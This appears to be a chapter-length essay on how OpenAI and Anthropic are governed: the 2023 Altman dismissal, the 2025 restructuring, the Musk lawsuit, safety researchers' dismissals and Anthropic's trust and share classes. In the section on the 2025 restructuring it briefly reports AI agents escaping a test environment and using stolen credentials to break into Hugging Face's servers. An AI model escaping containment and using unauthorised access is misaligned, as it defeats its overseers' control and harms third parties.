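The volunteers who rescued Croatian Wikipedia could remove its administrators without needing anything from them. OpenAI's board had an equally clear right to dismiss the company's chief executive, but it needed staff and investors to keep the company running. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but within five days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

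### A company underneath a charity

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity.

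Building large models soon cost far more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money but capped their profits, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, had no duty to make money for investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. Most directors had to be independent, meaning they owned no shares in the company. Altman, the chief executive, cited the board's power as a reason to trust OpenAI. In June 2023 he told an interviewer, "No one person should be trusted here."

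By then Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computers and held a licence to most of its technology. Three of the board's nine directors had left during 2023 and the remaining six could not agree on replacements, so four votes were now enough to dismiss anyone.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as its chairman. The four directors who made the decision were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

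The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but over the weekend she, other executives and investors pushed for Altman's return. Some of the investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

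Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

### What the board lacked

The board's right to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt, but almost everything valuable about OpenAI could leave. The employees had job offers, and Microsoft already had the computers and the licence they would need to continue their work. If the 700 people who signed the letter threatening to leave had gone, the board would have kept its charter and legal authority but only about 9% of the staff. They were making for Altman the same threat that Ferdinand Lassalle had made himself in 1864 to win his quarrel with the German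 workers' association.

Many of those people also had money at stake. In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, pointed out that the employees all had an interest in the for-profit company. The nonprofit's original staff had been moved into the company, so few people were left to stand up for the charity. The staff, the investors and Microsoft might each have restrained a reckless chief executive, but in November 2023 the threat to the company's value gave all of them a reason to want the chief executive back, which was a common-cause failure of all three checks.

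Money only partly explains the letter, because the board had also given employees no reason to side with it. It had no successor the staff would accept and no public evidence against Altman. Even an employee with no shares might have concluded that four people were wrecking the company for reasons they refused to give.

### Capture or correction

On one reading, the crisis was a capture, because the people the board was supposed to restrain overturned its decision and had a say in choosing its successors. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the directors for years, and that they had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. If so, the board was right to distrust him, and it lost because the other side had more to offer the staff.

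On the other reading, a small board made a hasty decision that it could not explain, and the people it affected corrected the mistake. An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired, supports parts of both readings. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents before finishing in March 2024. It concluded that the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) contrasts this finding with the popular belief that the directors had acted over AI safety. The lawyers also found that the board had been within its rights, but that it had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

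That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if he has done nothing that obliges it to. The new directors also owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and they published only a summary of the review. They declared their full confidence in him, and he rejoined the board. Altman later said he should have shown more grace and care in handling a disagreement with a former director.

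On both readings, the board's formal power depended on the consent of people who stood to lose money when the board used it. A better explanation might have won the staff over in 2023, but the same people would still have held the shares.

### The 2025 restructuring

Investors disliked the profit caps and the nonprofit's control. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end both, leaving the nonprofit with shares in the company and a programme of charitable grants. The plan needed the consent of the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, because state attorneys general supervise charities. Former employees and Nobel laureates urged them to object. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring that October.

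The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, which is more than the 10–20% suggested in early proposals. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The Foundation can appoint and remove all of them.

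The attorneys general attached conditions. The company's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before any significant change to the committee's authority. State officials can meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year.

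Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought these protections were stronger than those in OpenAI's earlier proposals, but noted that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 nine people, including Altman, belonged to both boards, and only two Foundation directors were not on the company's board. The Foundation could dismiss the company's directors, but removing all of them would take votes from at least four of those nine.

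The Foundation has its own financial conflict of interest. If halting a release reduced the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion at the 2025 valuation. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) describes how it had begun to use the resources it gained from the restructuring. The more grants the Foundation promises, the more a fall in the share price will hurt the people it wants to help, so a director could vote against a halt for entirely charitable reasons.

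The committee also does not normally decide whether a model is released. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. To stop a release, the committee would have to overrule that decision. One of the company's critics observed in an online discussion that much of the danger may arise before release, during training and internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The power to halt releases would not have prevented that, but the power to order changes to safety procedures might have.

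### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He wanted the for-profit structure unwound and $150 billion redirected to charity. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI.

The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which asked whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years from the alleged breach, or from when he should have known of it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the clock had started by 2019, when the for-profit company was set up, which would have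 made his August 2024 suit about two years late. Musk's lawyers argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove the profit caps, so he had sued well within the limit.

The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. She said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer called the decision "substantive" and the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

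In testimony, each side accused the other of wanting power. Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to make it part of Tesla. Musk said he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it, which is an awkward position for someone who argues that the for-profit was itself a betrayal. His lawyers had stronger evidence in a journal Brockman kept in the early years, where he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The entry shows that Brockman saw a moral problem at the time, but not that he later did what he had described, since by Brockman's account Musk walked away.

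The case also exposed a weakness in lawsuits as a remedy for capture. Capture tends to happen in small steps, and the deadline for suing runs from a particular step. Someone who sues after an early step may be unable to show much harm, but waiting until the whole change is visible may mean missing the deadline. The attorneys general had reviewed the restructuring before it happened, so they didn't face this problem.

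### A critic joins the board

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed a new director, Paul Christiano, who had warned in 2019 about the spread of influence-seeking patterns. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated AI models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Until then the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had been the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board.

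In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think AI companies, including OpenAI, were on track to make that risk acceptable. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk, and he asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

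Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI, was dismayed. He argued that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with less integrity, and he resigned from Constellation, a research centre where Christiano's ideas were influential. Another reader thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to reason with powerful institutions, as long as others stayed independent.

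A more specific worry was whether Christiano would speak out if the committee failed. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When this became public in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about it, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Christiano confirmed to readers that he had signed the standard agreement, which he had never mentioned publicly before. He gave an explanation that one reader found reasonable, and added that he owned no OpenAI shares.

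People concerned about the government's independence also criticized the appointment. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports complaints that AI companies were hiring officials to influence regulation. Christiano kept his post as a government adviser, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This reduces the conflict of interest, but it also removes an experienced evaluator from the government's evaluations.

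### The staff after 2023

The letter of November 2023 showed that OpenAI's employees could overrule its board when nearly all of them agreed. Small groups who disagreed with management have had much less influence. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. A company racing to release products has an obvious use for computing power set aside for long-term research.

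News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that the company's handling of the matter had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

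OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

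The public evidence can't settle this. OpenAI has not published the messages or named the rules at issue, and the researchers have an interest in describing their conduct favourably. Both accounts could be accurate if the researchers broke a rule that managers seldom enforce. It would help to know whether OpenAI has treated employees the same way when they shared similar information for commercial reasons. The Safety and Security Committee is well placed to find out, since it oversees safety practices across the company and its chairman has no seat on the company's board.

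Whoever is right, the dismissals could weaken outside oversight. An investigator like METR depends on employees to explain what the documents leave out. Employees who believe that a badly judged message could get them fired will be more careful about what they tell the next investigator.

### Did alignment research serve its purpose?

Ngo's objection to Christiano's appointment grew out of a longer argument, in his August 2026 essay *What just happened?*, about what safety researchers had achieved inside AI companies. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and their plan had been to make alignment advance faster than capabilities, meaning what the systems can do. Ngo argued that the researchers at OpenAI and its main competitors had mostly advanced capabilities. He called this pessimization, a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals.

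His account of OpenAI begins around 2018, when Christiano and others were proposing ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. In practice, their engineering work went into a simpler technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. OpenAI applied RLHF to its language models and found that people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a model with 175 billion that had not been trained this way.

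Other researchers used safety to justify making the models bigger. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the work on GPT-3, which used 10,000 specialised chips. Part of his argument was that researchers needed a model capable of a real conversation about human values. As Ngo understood it, Christiano opposed this internally. OpenAI then built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, reasoned that models that could look things up would be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined the project. A member of that team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew many billions of dollars into the race to build more capable AI.

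Ngo criticized how the researchers had reasoned about this acceleration, though he did not claim to know that it had been bad for the world. Someone who asks only whether a project helps "on the margin", given what everyone else will do, can nearly always imagine a scenario in which it does. A common argument was that rapid progress now would use up the easy gains and prevent a more dangerous leap later. Ngo remembers Altman using it, and felt deceived when he heard that Altman also planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make later leaps easier. Altman has defended the expansion as a way to make AI cheap and plentiful. Colleagues who had doubts rarely voiced them in public. Ngo counted himself among them, and was horrified to discover that he had once voted down a critical post for fear it would alienate OpenAI.

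If Ngo is right, nobody needed to plot this capture. It fits well with the mechanism Christiano himself described in 2019. Researchers gained money, colleagues and influence by arguing for building the next model and none of these by arguing against it, so arguments for building it spread.

Christiano had already defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF mattered little to the companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have hidden what the models could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. One reader was baffled that he would make the claim about profits so soon after ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment.

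Ngo thought the preference for the much smaller model refuted Christiano. But the comparison is flawed, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same group of people who then judged it. When a reader pressed him on this, Ngo accepted that correcting for it could shrink the small model's advantage considerably. He still found it suspicious that Christiano had left the result out.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on the supervision of advanced AI, gave the most detailed reply. He said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, because researchers have to study the simple method first to learn whether a more complicated one adds anything. He also expected any real progress on alignment to make AI more profitable, since unreliable behaviour is one of the products' main flaws. He agreed that he should change course if such work had made the world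 less safe, but said Ngo had not shown that it had. Current systems mostly don't cause havoc, and they reason in text that people can read. Marks thought alignment research deserved some of the credit for this, while Ngo put most of it down to luck.

Part of the disagreement is about which baseline to use. One critic argued that researchers have "pessimised" alignment only if it would be in better shape had they done nothing, and that comparing them with an imaginary group who worked only on alignment will always make them look bad. Another reader replied that the researchers at first promised to help alignment more than capabilities, and only later began talking about getting the right people into power. On this view, the shift in justification is a warning sign, whatever its effects.

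Jan Kulveit, who works with a small research group in Prague, raised a problem that resembles promotion at Alchemy. In early 2023 his group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable but kept quiet about them. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money for years. The best-known example of integrity in Ngo's essay is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left in protest and became famous for his warnings. Someone who refused to join would have remained unknown. The field therefore promotes people who accepted power at least once, even when it admires them for giving it up.

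Ngo has stronger evidence for what the researchers built than for why they built it. A reader told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and most pessimistic members, had praised an early OpenAI paper on RLHF. Ngo said this made him somewhat more inclined to think the research had been a reasonable bet at the time. But a former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling colleagues that WebGPT's safety argument was obviously wrong. At least some of the researchers had therefore heard the objection before ChatGPT existed.

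### Safeguards used and unused

| Safeguard | Use since the 2023 crisis |
|---|---|
| Board's power to dismiss the chief executive | None |
| Foundation's power to remove the company's directors | None known |
| Safety committee's power to halt a release | None known |
| Attorneys general's supervision of the charity | Helped keep the nonprofit in control in 2025 |
| Lawsuits | Musk's failed because it was late; he plans to appeal |
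| Outside investigations | WilmerHale on the dismissal in 2024, METR on the Hugging Face break-in in 2026 |
| Public objections by staff | Three researchers in October 2026, after losing their jobs |

The safeguards people have used all relied on someone outside the board or on staff willing to speak. Of these, only the attorneys general clearly changed how OpenAI is governed. They owned no shares in OpenAI and could withhold consent to a restructuring it wanted.

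There is no public evidence so far that the Foundation's committee has used its powers. It may have delayed a model or demanded changes in private, since OpenAI does not have to disclose such decisions. Publishing each request for a delay and the company's response, even months later, would let outsiders tell whether the committee seldom needs its powers or is afraid to use them.

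## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and the stock market

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they lost to staff and investors who had money at stake in the company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, tries to avoid this problem by letting people with no financial stake choose most of its directors. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing gave its founders a majority of the votes on most other matters that shareholders decide. Stokel-Walker asked who could say no if the company's mission and its commercial interests collided.

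Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI Group, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors have a lot of discretion in weighing that purpose against profit, so it matters who appoints them.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock. Classes A and N are ordinary investments. Classes T, F and E give their holders votes but no share of the profits.

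The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds the single Class T share. The trustees use it to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. They have no vote on other general matters and no authority over daily management or strategy.

The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders: Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president and chair of the board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

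*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's votes. The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which let them vote on only a few matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls these "specified protections". Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but never more than 49.9% of the total vote. Class N shares belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google and carry votes only where the law requires them.

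| Holder | Appoints and removes | Can amend or block | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (Class T) | Most directors, and its own future trustees | Nothing at general shareholder votes | No expiry date |
| Founders (Class F) | The other directors | General shareholder proposals; can overrule the Trust with the employees | Fewer than three founders for 90 days |
| Employees (Class E) | Nobody | Certain protections; can overrule the Trust with the founders | When they leave, if the votes go with the job |
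| Public (Class A) | Nobody, as long as the founders agree | Nothing, unless the founders are deadlocked | No expiry date |
| Partners (Class N) | Nobody | Nothing, with rare legal exceptions | Shares generally become Class A when sold to an outsider |

The seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic, but when they agree, they control about 55% of the general votes, counting their ordinary shares. The 10% is an estimate. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares.

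### The Trust's first three years

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, at the end of a funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, left in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two years later. The Trust gained power over the board in stages, and was due to be able to elect a majority by 2027. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a legal account of the design from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls it "a kind of modest experiment".

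Trustees serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones, though Anthropic says they consult the company. In October 2026 there were four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chairman, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called Bernanke a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still questioned.

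The Trust has been slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis written shortly before the listing, works out who elected each director. The board had seven seats, and the Trust was entitled to fill four. It filled the fourth on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. The Trust's directors then held a majority for just over five weeks, until Jay Kreps, another of its choices, resigned on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest.

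The trustees still had not replaced Kreps on 7 October, four and a half months later. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Because Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break ties, Dario Amodei could have decided any vote that set one group against the other during those months. Much as at Croatian Wikipedia, the people already there gained power without having to seize it, because others had left a role unfilled.

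Outsiders also had trouble learning what the Trust could do. When loops wrote, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, or a separate voting agreement, which might have restricted whom they could appoint. The charter did require Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That notice gives trustees a chance to object through their directors, if they have any in place.

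### Who can overrule the Trust

The 2023 design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. According to the Harvard forum's account, this was a failsafe against the trustees, and the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Critics thought it might defeat the Trust's purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

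*Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter, found that one route to changing the Trust required 85% of the general voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares. Changing the Trust through the charter also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so any two directors chosen by the Trust could have blocked the change. This protection would have meant little if the unpublished trust agreement contained an easier route. By September 2026, loops found, the charter no longer gave shareholders a way to override the Trust, so any such power had to come from the trust agreement.

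The prospectus introduced a different arrangement. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose essays on slack and corporate mazes appeared earlier, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The founders' own share is not enough, because it carries no vote on the directors the Trust elects. The employees are therefore supposed to check both sides, by refusing to help the founders or by helping them stop reckless trustees.

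How well this works depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need and how independent those employees are. About 91% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so even a rule requiring 85% of employees would not have protected OpenAI's board. Class E shares pay nothing, but AI companies usually give their staff ordinary shares as well. If the Trust's directors halted a profitable release, the employees asked to overrule them would have their own money at stake.

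If the founders were hiding safety problems, employees would also probably hear about it before the trustees, and many of them joined Anthropic because they cared about safety. An anonymous ballot would let them refuse the founders without risking their jobs. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, signed a letter that their colleagues could read.

### A takeover by outside shareholders

Suppose a group of investors wants Anthropic to drop an expensive safety programme. Even if they bought every Class A share, including the founders', they would have 49.9% of the vote, and the founders could still defeat them with the Class F share. Nor could the investors replace the Trust's directors. The structure is better at preventing this kind of takeover than the other two considered here.

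The founders could remove the obstacle themselves. If four of them sided with the investors, the Class F votes would too. If one founder had left and the other six split three to three, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, so investors who won 60% of those would win the election. If five founders left and nobody restored their number within 90 days, the share would disappear.

Outsiders would still face the Trust and another barrier, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies once widely used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a new majority of shareholders has to wait years to replace the whole board.

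Investors can put pressure on Anthropic without winning a vote. If they sell, the share price falls, which makes it harder for the company to raise money and reduces the wealth of its founders and employees at the same time. The trustees are the only people in the structure who lose nothing. A falling share price is therefore the most likely common-cause failure, and the override could let the people who lose money remove the trust, the only safeguard that the falling price doesn't affect.

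### A takeover by the founders

Suppose four founders decide to use Anthropic's technology to gain political power. They control the general shareholder vote, and two of the seven sit on the board. The Trust could stop them by electing directors who would dismiss the chief executive. To prevent that, the founders would need the employees' help to overrule the Trust, or they would have to keep the trustees from acting.

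The second route would attract less attention. Anthropic has a say in choosing trustees and supplies much of what they know about the company. At least two of the four trustees in October ran large organisations, so they had little time to investigate. Founders who wanted a passive Trust could recommend distinguished, busy people and send them long briefings, as the chairman of the invented release committee did. Sincere founders might recommend the same people, which makes this kind of capture hard to recognise from outside.

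The Trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, which also oversees the company's governance and is meant to oversee her. The trustees still elect their own directors. A separate board committee on safety and risk consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. loops infers that the Trust elected both.

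The Class F share becomes easier to capture as founders leave, until it disappears. Suppose each founder has an independent 5% chance of being a power-seeker. The chance that at least four of the seven are power-seekers is about 1 in 5,000. When only three founders remain, two of them control the vote, and the chance that at least two are power-seekers is about 1 in 140, nearly 40 times higher. The real chances are not independent, since the founders chose to work together and two of them are siblings, but the calculation still shows the direction of the change.

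### A takeover by the trustees

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but they could still want power, or accept a future job from someone who does. Suppose three of five trustees form a faction. If a simple majority chooses new trustees, the faction could refuse to re-elect the other two and replace them with allies within a year. It could then fill most of the board with loyalists and have the board dismiss Dario Amodei.

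The founders and employees could overrule the trustees, who have no power to cancel the founders' share. The agreement, as its designers described it in 2023, also lets shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough ask a court to enforce the Trust's terms. But courts can be slow, and a new chief executive could start replacing employees before a vote.

This protection gets much weaker over time. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Class F share would then be gone, so the founders could no longer help overrule the Trust. The Trust, which appoints its own members, would control most of the board of what may be one of the most powerful companies in the world. Trustees who wanted control would therefore do best to wait until enough founders have left.

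Anthropic has planned for its Class T share ending up with someone who isn't committed to its mission. According to Reuters reporting published by KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. They need 2% of the shares in a private company, which would have cost $30 billion at Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, but only $2 million worth of shares in a listed one. Going public therefore made it much easier for outsiders to sue, although judges usually defer to directors on how to balance competing interests.

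### For and against founder control

Anthropic argues that the founders will protect its mission from the market, and describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. An investor who wants higher profits next quarter may not care whether a model is safe to release. Without the Class F share, a few large funds could elect every director the Trust doesn't choose.

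Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic, which reduces their financial motive but does not change their votes. At the expected valuation, each founder's holding would be worth about $21 billion, of which about $4 billion would remain. That is still far more than Dario Amodei's pay for 2025, which was nearly $18 million according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

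Founder control is common, and investors have often done well from it. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980 such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have trailed by 2.4. This may be partly because founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes. The comparison also measures returns to shareholders, and Anthropic wants to be able to put other goals ahead of those returns.

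Critics reply that the arrangement moves the danger instead of removing it. Wise complained that investors must trust the founders to be good stewards, since investors' votes can't change how the company is run. Anthropic was open about this. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company had asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' control, and the prospectus warns buyers that they generally can't affect a vote "regardless of how they vote". This makes it hard to call the change a seizure of power. But the people whom Anthropic's technology could harm had no vote on the change, and it benefited the people who proposed it.

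Mowshowitz objected to the Trust, which he thought looked like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety first among its trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees in October was mainly known for work on it. A former central banker may be better than an AI researcher at standing up to a chief executive, but is less likely to notice that a safety test was badly designed. Mowshowitz also thought the prospectus played down the danger of advanced AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the founders had begun adjusting their message to suit investors before any investor could vote against them.

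### Three companies compared

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they want AI to benefit humanity, but they have very different legal structures. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation, and OpenAI has changed its structure twice since it began as a nonprofit. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, examines whether these structures affect what the companies do. It came out on the day Anthropic listed on the stock market.

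Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor, examined each company's structure and practices and considered how anyone could enforce its mission. She found that all three companies ultimately follow the market and settle conflicts in favour of financial interests. She attributes this to AI's need for so much capital that every company has to keep investors willing to pay.

Anthropic's finances support this explanation, even though the company looks rich. It had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand but had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. The cash gives it less slack than it seems to, because it covers only about a sixth of that commitment, and the company would still owe the rest if its board halted sales for safety reasons.

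Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry extra votes. If Lévesque is right about Alphabet, a founder majority doesn't by itself keep a company from following the market. Anthropic could answer that Alphabet has no trust and that its founders never took on a legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose.

A study of three companies can't separate the effects of structure from those of the companies' other differences. All three compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, so similar behaviour may mean that structure doesn't matter, or that competition is currently strong enough to hide its effects. OpenAI can be compared with its earlier self, but its size and products changed along with its structure. An observer can't easily count the harmful projects a board quietly turned down, so decisions that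 favoured profit are more visible than those that didn't. Founder LLC received its share only as part of the listing, too late for the study to cover how the founders would use it.

### No open conflict so far

The Trust and the founders have not yet clashed in public, and there is no public record of the trustees forcing the founders to give up something they wanted. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US defence department was between the company and the government, so it did not test whether the trustees would stand up to the founders. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, through their choice of directors or their advice.

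A real test would be for the Trust to insist on something that costs the founders and employees a lot of money. Until then, the Trust's appointments are the best evidence. The trustees had an empty seat of their own to fill in October. Outsiders can see how long they take to fill it, whether they choose someone able to judge a safety test, and whether that person has ever publicly disagreed with Anthropic.

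## The US government and the AI companies, 2025 to 2026

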